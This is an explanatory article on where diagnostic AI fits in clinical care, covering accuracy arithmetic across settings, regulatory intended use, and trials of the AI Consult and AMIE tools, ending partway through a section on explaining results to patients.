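# Where AI diagnostic support fits in clinical care: consultation, explanation, second reading, screening and home use

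## Diagnostic AI and the roles it can play in care

Diagnostic AI is software that uses information about a person's health to help determine which disease, if any, the person has. The input may be an X-ray, a photograph of the retina, a recording of the lungs or a written account of symptoms. The output may be a number, a mark on an image, a recommendation to see a specialist or several paragraphs of advice. Radiologists have worked with simple versions for about thirty years. Current versions are far more capable, and doctors, screening programmes and patients at home can use them.

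The same diagnostic software can play different roles in care, depending on who sees its output, when they see it, and who acts on it. A program that finds breast cancer on mammograms can check a radiologist's reading afterwards, or it can pick out the women whose images no radiologist needs to see. If the program misses a cancer, a radiologist has still looked at the image when the program was checking a reading, but nobody has when it was clearing women on its own.

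### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood that the picture shows a particular disease. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, that programmers of older software had to specify which shapes, sizes and textures counted as suspicious. A modern classifier learns such features from large numbers of images, mostly ones that people have already labelled with the right answer.

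A score leads to action only once somebody has chosen a threshold above which the tool flags an image. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms, so two hospitals can run the same classifier with different thresholds and get different results. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening model whose update substantially changed the share of women it sent for further tests, so its users had to set the threshold again. Yet *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, lists threshold selection among the details that diagnostic AI papers frequently leave out.

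Classifiers can also be very narrow. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags a frontal chest X-ray if it detects fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) file that the consultancy Innolitics republishes. The software has no output for a tumour or a broken rib.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language. Users can type or paste in any text, such as a list of symptoms, a blood result or a doctor's letter. It has no fixed list of diseases and no threshold that a hospital can adjust. Some newer models also accept images. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a January 2026 review article, describes an early one, Flamingo-CXR, which drafted chest X-ray reports that experts found clinically acceptable under constrained conditions. The review also found that models with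 only general training often did poorly on specialised image tasks.

This difference in output makes LLMs harder to test than classifiers. A classifier either flags an image or doesn't. An LLM may name the right disease third in a list of five, or name it first but then advise the patient to wait two weeks. Researchers have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they can calculate accuracy, and two teams can reasonably decide differently.

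### From first symptom to diagnosis

A 58-year-old woman who has had a cough for six weeks may first ask a chatbot whether it needs attention. If she sees her general practitioner, the doctor can give an LLM her history and examination findings and get back a list of possible causes. If the doctor orders a chest X-ray, software can check the image quality as the technologist takes it, move the image up the radiologist's queue, mark a suspicious spot, or compare the radiologist's finished report with its own findings and flag any disagreement. The result goes back to the general practitioner, who makes a diagnosis and tells her in a letter. She may then ask a chatbot what the letter means.

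She could also have entered the health system through screening, which tests people who have no symptoms of the disease and starts with an invitation. Software may assess her images first, and its result may decide whether she gets a call for further tests or a letter saying that all is well. If she gets the call, she then follows the same path as a patient with symptoms.

Moving images up the queue is the simplest of these roles, since radiologists still read every image and only the order changes. But this can speed up some reports and delay others. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a hospital deployment in which reordering cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a clot in the lungs. In a simulation with chest X-rays, the average wait for a report of a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest wait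 could grow unless the designers built in a safeguard. If the software misses an urgent case, that case goes to the back of the queue.

Doctors had to decide where tests belong in care long before AI. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) sorted new medical tests into replacement, triage and add-on tests. A replacement test is used instead of an existing one. A triage test is used before the existing test, and only patients with a particular result go on to have both. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, are a short checklist that spares many people with a sore ankle an X-ray. An add-on test is used after the existing test. For example, clinicians may reserve expensive PET scans for cancer patients in whom ordinary scans found no distant spread. A triage test can be less accurate than the test that follows it and still be useful, because its purpose is to spare people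 a slower, more expensive or more invasive test.

The scheme assumes that a clinician receives the result. It works well for AI when that is true, but there may be no clinician when someone uses a chatbot on a phone.

### Five roles

The main roles can be told apart by who sees the output, whether it arrives before or after the clinician's own judgement, who acts on it, and what happens when the tool raises no concern.

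People tend to skip the question of what happens when the software misses something, though it probably matters most for safety. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. The software does not remove any cases from the queue, and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases". If it misses a brain bleed, a radiologist still reads that scan in its usual turn.

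IDx-DR, by contrast, is autonomous, meaning that its result takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. It either refers the patient to an eye care professional or recommends another test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). The FDA authorised it in April 2018. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it was the first device authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

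| Role | Who sees the output | Before or after the clinician's judgement | Who acts on it | What happens when the tool raises no concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising during a consultation | The clinician | Before the clinician settles on a diagnosis | The clinician, who may accept or reject it | The consultation goes on, and the clinician may still think of the disease |
| Explaining a decision | The patient | After | The patient, who follows the plan, questions it or drops it | The diagnosis stands, with only the clinician's own explanation |
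| Second reader of images | The radiologist, or a colleague who settles disagreements | After the first reading | The clinicians who read the image | The first reading stands |
| Screening and preventive examinations | The screening service | Before, or in place of, a clinician's reading | The service, which refers the person or clears them | The person may wait until the next round with no clinician having looked |
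| Home use | The person at home | Before, and perhaps with no clinician afterwards | The person at home | The person may decide not to seek care |

Each row describes the simplest version of a role, but real services combine roles. A screening programme, for example, can use AI as a second reader while a radiologist still reads every image. Reading arrangements also vary, and in some the radiologist sees the AI's marks from the start.

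The same LLM may advise both clinicians and people at home. Software that gives a clinician advice to accept or reject is called decision support, which implies that the user is able to reject the advice. A doctor who gets an odd suggestion can examine the patient again, while a person at home has only the symptoms and the answer to go on.

In explanation, unlike the other four roles, the tool isn't looking for disease. It can still do harm, for instance by telling a patient that a drug is optional when the doctor meant the patient to take it permanently.

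Brady and colleagues give purchasers a useful way to think about such errors. How often an error occurs is only the start. A purchaser should also ask how likely it is that somebody in the workflow will notice it, how likely that person is to correct it, and what happens to the patient otherwise. A second reader's false alarm lands in front of a radiologist who has just formed a view of the same image, so there is at least something to set it against. A false reassurance at home may come to light only when the disease gets worse. (How reliably clinicians do catch errors is an empirical matter, and the table doesn't settle it.)

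### Intended use

A tool's role is what people actually do with it, whereas the intended use of a medical product is the maker's formal statement of what it is for, who uses it and on whom. Regulators approve a product only for its intended use. UK government guidance, *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, treats "intended use" and "intended purpose" as interchangeable and takes the meaning from the maker's labels, instructions and promotional materials, so an advertisement can help define what a product is for. Legal rules differ between countries, but the concept is much the same.

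The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* defines the use of IDx-DR narrowly. Health care providers may use it to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, with images from a specific camera, the Topcon NW400. A negative result doesn't mean that the eye is healthy. The summary includes a warning that patients should not rely on the result for any other disease, and that people with diabetes may also be at higher risk of glaucoma.

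For radiology, the FDA has gone further and made the software's role part of its legal category. On 22 January 2020 it published rules for three types of image software. The first marks regions of an image that may be abnormal, and the order in the Federal Register (2020) excludes its use for triage or for recommending a diagnosis. The second characterises a lesion as more or less suspicious for cancer, but under the current rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinical user makes the decisions. The third sends alerts about urgent scans and is not allowed to point to any location in the image.

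The categories call for different evidence. Makers of software that marks or characterises lesions must show that clinicians read images better with it. Makers of alert software must show effective triage, for example a shorter time until someone looks at an urgent scan. Alert software could pass that test without improving how clinicians read images. The FDA accordingly lists, among its risks, clinicians using the alerts to interpret scans and hospitals running the software on patients or scanners it was not meant for.

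The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, asks makers whether their software's output is linked to the disease, whether the software computes that output reliably, and whether using it achieves the intended purpose "in your target population in the context of clinical care" (IMDRF, 2017). Laboratory work can largely answer the first two questions, but the third can't be answered until the software's role in care has been decided.

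### How to measure accuracy

Four quantities recur in research on diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity start from people whose true condition is known and ask what the test does with them. A patient with an alarm in hand is in the reverse position, knowing the result and wanting to know the condition. Positive predictive value answers that question, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the tool:

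positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of the whole group who are ill and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are well and flagged. When the disease is rare, nearly everyone is well, so even a small error rate among them can produce far more false alarms than true detections.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, warns that a single performance figure can reflect the mix of ill and healthy people in the sample as well as the quality of the test. As an extreme example, if 0.6% of a group has a disease, a program that never flags anyone is right for 99.4% of them.

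Trials of AI in care often test whether a new method is non-inferior, meaning that it is either no worse than the old one or worse by no more than a margin the investigators set in advance. If the results rule out a larger loss, the new method counts as non-inferior. This may justify adopting it because it is quicker or cheaper, but does not show that it is more accurate.

### One tool, three groups of people

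Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 people are tested with it. IDx-DR came close to this, with 87.3% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity in a trial of more than 900 adults with diabetes, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. In a consultation, where patients have come because something is wrong, 20% might have the disease. Among people who try the tool at home, the figure might be 2%, which is purely illustrative. In screening, it might be 0.6%.

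| Setting | Prevalence | People with the disease | True alarms | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69% |
| Home use | 2% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 980 | 16% |
| Screening | 0.6% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 994 | 5% |

The tool is the same in every row. In the consultation, about seven in ten alarms are right, so a doctor can take one fairly seriously. At home, roughly five alarms in six are wrong, and each false alarm may send a worried person to a doctor. In screening, about 18 healthy people are frightened or recalled for every case the tool finds. This balance of benefit and harm is very different from that in the clinic, but screening can still be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the follow-up test is quick and harmless.

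The tool misses one ill person in ten in every setting, so it misses the most people where disease is most common: 200 in the clinic, compared with 20 at home and 6 in screening. A person without an alarm still has about a 1 in 37 chance of being ill in the clinic, 1 in 442 at home and 1 in 1,492 in screening. But a missed case can still be more dangerous at home or in screening. The 200 patients in the clinic are already seeing a doctor, while the 20 at home may have nobody else looking for the disease and the 6 in screening may wait until the next round.

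One remedy is a stricter threshold. For half of the screening alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5%, and raising the threshold that far would normally lower sensitivity somewhat. The other remedy is to use the tool on a group in which the condition is more common. Brady and colleagues give the example of a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Collapsed lungs are more common among hospital inpatients, so a hospital that runs the tool only on them will see fewer false alarms. Restricting IDx-DR to adults with diabetes has a similar effect.

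Accuracy shown in one role therefore does not carry over to another. The arithmetic above understates the problem because it holds sensitivity and specificity at 90% throughout, whereas Bossuyt and colleagues point out that both can vary across subgroups of patients. People who see a doctor about symptoms often have disease advanced enough to notice, and a large tumour is easier to find than a small one. A tool that detects 90% of the cancers in a hospital may well detect a smaller share in a screening programme, where more of the cancers are early. Specificity can also rise or fall, because patients in a clinic have other illnesses that may resemble the one sought, while healthy people at home may photograph a mole in bad light.

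Brady and colleagues write that differences in scanners, imaging protocols, patients' ages and other diseases can also make a tool's errors in use differ from its errors in testing. They advise great caution, for instance, before a children's hospital adopts a tool that its maker tested only on adults. They prefer to check the tool by running it on the hospital's own past cases before anyone relies on it.

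A study's design can also limit its results to one role. Bossuyt and colleagues describe an efficient way to test an add-on, in which researchers give the new test only to patients in whom the existing tests found nothing, and confirm the diagnosis only in those it flags. This measures how many extra cases and extra false alarms the new test produces, which a hospital needs to know before adding a second reader. A screening service that wants to remove its first reader needs to know how many cases the new test would miss on its own, and this design cannot estimate that.

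## The case for advising the clinician during the consultation

A clinician who gets advice from AI during a consultation can check it against the patient in front of her and ignore it if it makes no sense. Supporters of this use see that check as the main safeguard. They expect the software to make mistakes, but they also expect the clinician to discard most of the bad advice and use the good advice to correct her own mistakes.

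NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, from July 2026, describes how Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The software had only the heart rate in the notes to work from, so finding the murmur required someone who could examine the boy.

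Njeri is a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who sees patients alone, often with nobody more senior to ask. Clinical officers deliver much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. If so, access to a clinic isn't enough, and better decisions there could save lives.

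A supporter of the tool Njeri uses told Time that it is "not dictating what the care is" and gives corrective nudges only when the clinician needs them. Whether it works that way depends a good deal on its design.

### AI Consult: checking the notes as the clinician types

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult into its electronic medical record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians using the first version, in 2024, had to click a button to get feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically.

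The clinician types her notes as usual, in separate fields for the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications. Each time she finishes one and moves on, the system sends everything she has entered so far to GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI. It also sends instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of when to raise each level of alert. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

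Green appears as a tick and means the check found no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or leave alone. Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her plan or keep it. If she changes it, the system runs the check again.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. Penda also had to adjust how readily red alerts appeared, which it did by rewording the LLM's instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule.

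### AMIE: interviewing the patient before the visit

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients chat by text with Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) up to five days before their appointment with the clinician. This version of AMIE is built on Gemini 2.5, Google's LLM.

AMIE starts with basic details and the main complaint. It then asks about symptoms and medical history, choosing each question based on which diagnoses are still plausible and what information is missing. During the chat it keeps an updated summary of the case and a working list of diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see. Before giving any opinion, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it. It then presents some possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer that the patient should discuss them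 with the clinician, and answers any remaining questions.

The clinician receives a summary and the full transcript, including the possible diagnoses, so she can start the appointment by checking a history instead of collecting one. Clinicians in the study compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student.

AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written, so she has formed at least a first impression by herself. AMIE's list can reach her before she has seen the patient, and the patient has seen it too.

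### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, though their visit counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. They asked 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

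From March onwards, after a month to get used to the tool, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

The reductions are relative to very high error rates. The published figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of the comparison group's visits and a treatment error in more than half. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these unusually high rates, and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. The raters also didn't agree very well with each other. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on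 whether it contained a diagnostic error was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The raters also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asks the right question but doesn't record the answer looks careless to a rater, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

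Patients' own reports don't show whether the advice helped. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily produce that difference, and Penda had answers from only about 39% of patients. Whether patients later seek care elsewhere is also a poor guide to quality. Those who had received drugs that the raters thought inappropriate did so less often (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%).

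Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, which included one death in each group. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. AI Consult was running invisibly for that group so that Penda could compare alerts, and the clinician never saw its several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool raised several red alerts advising the clinician to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw these alerts. The death occurred early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear on screen and Penda wasn't yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them.

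Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of AI Consult could have prevented both deaths. This is plausible because the alerts in both cases concerned the danger the patient was actually in. A red alert alone would be weaker evidence, since the first check was red in 45% to 50% of all visits in the comparison group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk.

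### A trial that followed the patients

The global health non-profit PATH (2025) sponsored a trial to test whether AI Consult could prevent missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and Agweyu and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026. The tool again used GPT-4o, in its May 2025 release. Newer models have since surpassed it, and the investigators describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time.

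The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system without it. Each patient's group therefore depended on which officer they saw (cluster randomisation). The trial included 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events counted.

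Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). For an outcome this rare, that means roughly 23% fewer failures with AI Consult. But the interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI Consult reduced failures.

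The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the detection of malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the LLM cost 4 cents. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

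### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This can happen when the two groups come from different mixes of clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one with much sicker patients.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
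| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Adjustment corrects this by comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results.

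The real groups were uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while Pipeline supplied 90 with and 585 without. Randomising 103 officers can easily leave such gaps, since one officer may see a large share of a clinic's patients. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so attributing it to the clinic mix is an inference, though a likely one. Differences between individual officers could have had the same effect, and the statistical model also allowed for those.

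The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it depends on a model and is still imprecise. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI Consult in 14 of 16. This is weaker evidence of agreement than 16 independent results would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The panel examined 1,000 outputs that carried a red alert. It judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so, about 92% in total. It rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest. These are good results for the alerts that appeared, but they don't measure how often the tool stayed green when it should have shown a red alert.

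Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and didn't follow it in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel decided that the choice to follow or not follow the advice wasn't clinically justified.

This is a problem for the case for this role, which relies on clinicians to tell good advice from bad. Nearly all of the advice was good, so most of the unjustified choices must have involved setting aside useful advice. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 of the 1,000 cases, so many of these choices must have involved acting on one part of it and leaving out another. The panel did have the advantage of judging from a file, without patients waiting. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time but seldom wrong.

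### Does the tool not help, or were failures too rare?

The trial can be read as showing that AI Consult improves notes and plans without making patients noticeably better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have something minor that will pass. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Penda also had regular audits and peer review before the trial, which left less for the software to improve.

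The other interpretation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an advisory pop-up. Bilal Mateen, another investigator and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

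The number of patients needed depends heavily on the size and type of the effect. A standard calculation, using the trial's allowances for clustering and dropout, suggests that about 40,000 patients would be enough to confirm a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Agweyu and colleagues link their figure of more than 100,000 to hospitalisation and death, which are rarer still.

Several features of the trial could also have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could pick up habits from each other. Some of those without AI Consult may have used it in the earlier study and kept what they learned. Follow-up lasted only two weeks. If Njeri had sent the infant home and his cold had cleared up, his treatment might well have counted as a success even though his heart defect was still undiscovered.

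The evidence rules out very large effects. A halving of the odds of failure lies just outside the confidence interval, and the average change in risk was probably between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A modest benefit is quite possible. The trial couldn't confirm one because failures were rare, but that rarity isn't evidence that a benefit exists. Clinics that adopt the tool now can expect better notes and treatment plans at little cost, but any gain in patients' health is unproven.

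### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Many earlier comparisons of doctors and AI used written cases or old records. Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints completed a chat with AMIE, and 98 then saw a clinician. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about the first 50 chats, then the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays.

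A physician watched every chat live over a video call with screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, became very distressed by the interaction, asked to stop, or faced potential clinical harm from the conversation. No chat met any of these conditions. The physician commented during chats three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. The physician also talked to each patient right after the chat and could correct any errors.

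None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but with so few chats the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The result also applies only to AMIE with a doctor watching, which few clinics could afford for every patient.

To measure accuracy, three doctors reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and somewhere in its list of up to seven in 90%.

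These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because its list may have influenced the diagnoses it was judged against. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested largely on the judgement of a clinician who may have already read the list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases, but they may have been easier. It remained high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

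Other physicians then rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the clinicians without knowing which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were rated more practical and more cost-effective. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) suggests that this was because the clinicians could examine patients, see their records and draw on experience of the local clinic. The clinicians also had AMIE's transcript, so they weren't working independently of it.

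The study didn't test AMIE on emergencies. Clinic staff had already turned away patients who needed emergency care, and the investigators excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. None of the participants had to go to an emergency department. A clinic therefore can't tell from the results whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack that a patient described as indigestion, or how often it would send people to hospital unnecessarily.

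The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved care. Clinicians who had read AMIE's output found it helpful for preparing in 75% of 44 surveys. In another 16 surveys, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read it before the appointment.

A larger study could fill some of these gaps. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced in February 2026 a randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, subject to ethics board approval. The study would recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare conversational AI with standard practice in online care. Unlike the Boston study, it could show whether the AI changes what happens to patients.

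### Ignored alerts, incomplete notes and anchoring

Good advice helps only if the clinician acts on it. At the start of the 2025 Penda study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the figure was about the same whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Others found the alerts slow or wrong, and one complained of getting red warnings about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

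Penda responded by coaching clinicians, having enthusiastic colleagues promote the tool at each clinic, and showing clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this period, compared with 4% in the first month, a difference that could have been due to chance. The later trial added no such incentives, which may partly explain why clinicians so often did not use good advice.

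A ranking rewards clinicians for resolving red alerts even when the alerts are wrong. This could encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite better evidence against it.

AI Consult also depends on what the clinician types. If she doesn't ask about chest pain, or doesn't record the answer, the LLM can't take the answer into account. Three of the 12 safety reports in the 2025 study involved missing history or notes that the tool could not have made up for. It also missed problems when the notes were fuller, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

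A green tick means only that the LLM found no serious problem in the notes it received, so it can falsely reassure the clinician. Korom and colleagues found that physicians still identified a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last check of the treatment was green. The rates were much higher after red, at 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours are still informative.

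AMIE gets its information from the patient instead. This avoids gaps in the clinician's notes but creates others, because AMIE can't see the patient's records or press on a painful abdomen. Two people had to leave the Boston study during the chat because they wanted to discuss complaints that the study excluded, which differed from the reasons on their bookings.

The remaining danger is anchoring, which means settling on an early idea and giving later evidence too little weight. A clinician who reads "probably acid reflux" before meeting a patient may ask fewer questions about the heart. The physicians who supervised AMIE's chats raised this concern in interviews, but the study didn't measure it. An analysis of AMIE's own reasoning gives the concern some support. In chats that ended with the right diagnosis, AMIE was often close from the first exchange and improved as it asked more questions.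 In chats that ended with the wrong one, further questions didn't help, but AMIE's confidence still rose. A clinician who starts from AMIE's list could therefore inherit an early mistake without any sign of it.

AI Consult carries less of this risk at the point of diagnosis, because the clinician enters her diagnosis before the tool comments on it. In Boston, clinicians received the patient's history and AMIE's list together. A clinic that uses AMIE could instead give the clinician the history first and hold back the list until she has written down what she thinks.

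## The case for explaining a clinician's decision to the patient

Explaining a clinician's diagnosis to the patient looks like the safest of the five roles for an AI tool. The clinician has already made the diagnosis, and the tool only has to put it into words the patient can follow. If the explanation is poor, the diagnosis and treatment plan are still the clinician's, and the patient can still ask about them.

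Patients also have a clear need for these explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act requires US health systems to release test results to patients immediately, so many people read theirs before discussing them with a clinician. Patients in the UK can open their radiology reports on the NHS App. But radiologists write these reports for other clinicians, and few have time to write a second version for the patient. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which LLMs rewrote the reports. The CT reports had an average US reading grade of 13.4, roughly the first year of university, before rewriting and 7.3 afterward.

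### How a note becomes plain language

An explanation tool sends the clinician's text to an LLM with instructions for rewriting it. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification* (Garg, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the instructions used for CT reports at a cancer hospital in New Delhi. The LLM must start with the main finding, avoid jargon, mention whether the tumour has spread, give no treatment advice and end by telling the patient to consult the doctor. A second set of instructions produces an explanation in Hindi.

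The LLM replaces hard words with easy ones and adds definitions, comparisons and background. Alabed and colleagues found that the simplified reports were often longer than the originals. The additions may help the reader, but the clinician didn't write them.

Tools differ in whether a clinician sees the text before the patient does. At Stanford Health Care, an LLM (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) drafts a comment on a laboratory, imaging or pathology result inside the medical record, and the clinician can edit the draft before sending it. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed 93 of the 244 clinicians who used the tool in early 2025. Of those surveyed, 72% found it useful for laboratory results, and the median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result. But some complained that drafts skipped abnormal laboratory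 values or explained them wrongly.

Patiently AI, a phone app, has no such step. The user types or dictates a note, chooses a reader (adult, teenager, child or carer) and a tone (informative, friendly or reassuring), and GPT-4o writes the explanation. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* describes a third arrangement, in which patients ask an assistant in the hospital's portal about their own results. A clinician can't approve those answers in advance, because they depend on what the patient asks.

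### Whether patients understand more

In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, Lamb (2026) asked 54 adults to compare five medical notes with versions by the app Patiently AI. They preferred the app's version in 70% of the 270 ratings and the original in 21%. They also correctly answered 98% of factual questions, such as which drug the doctor had added.

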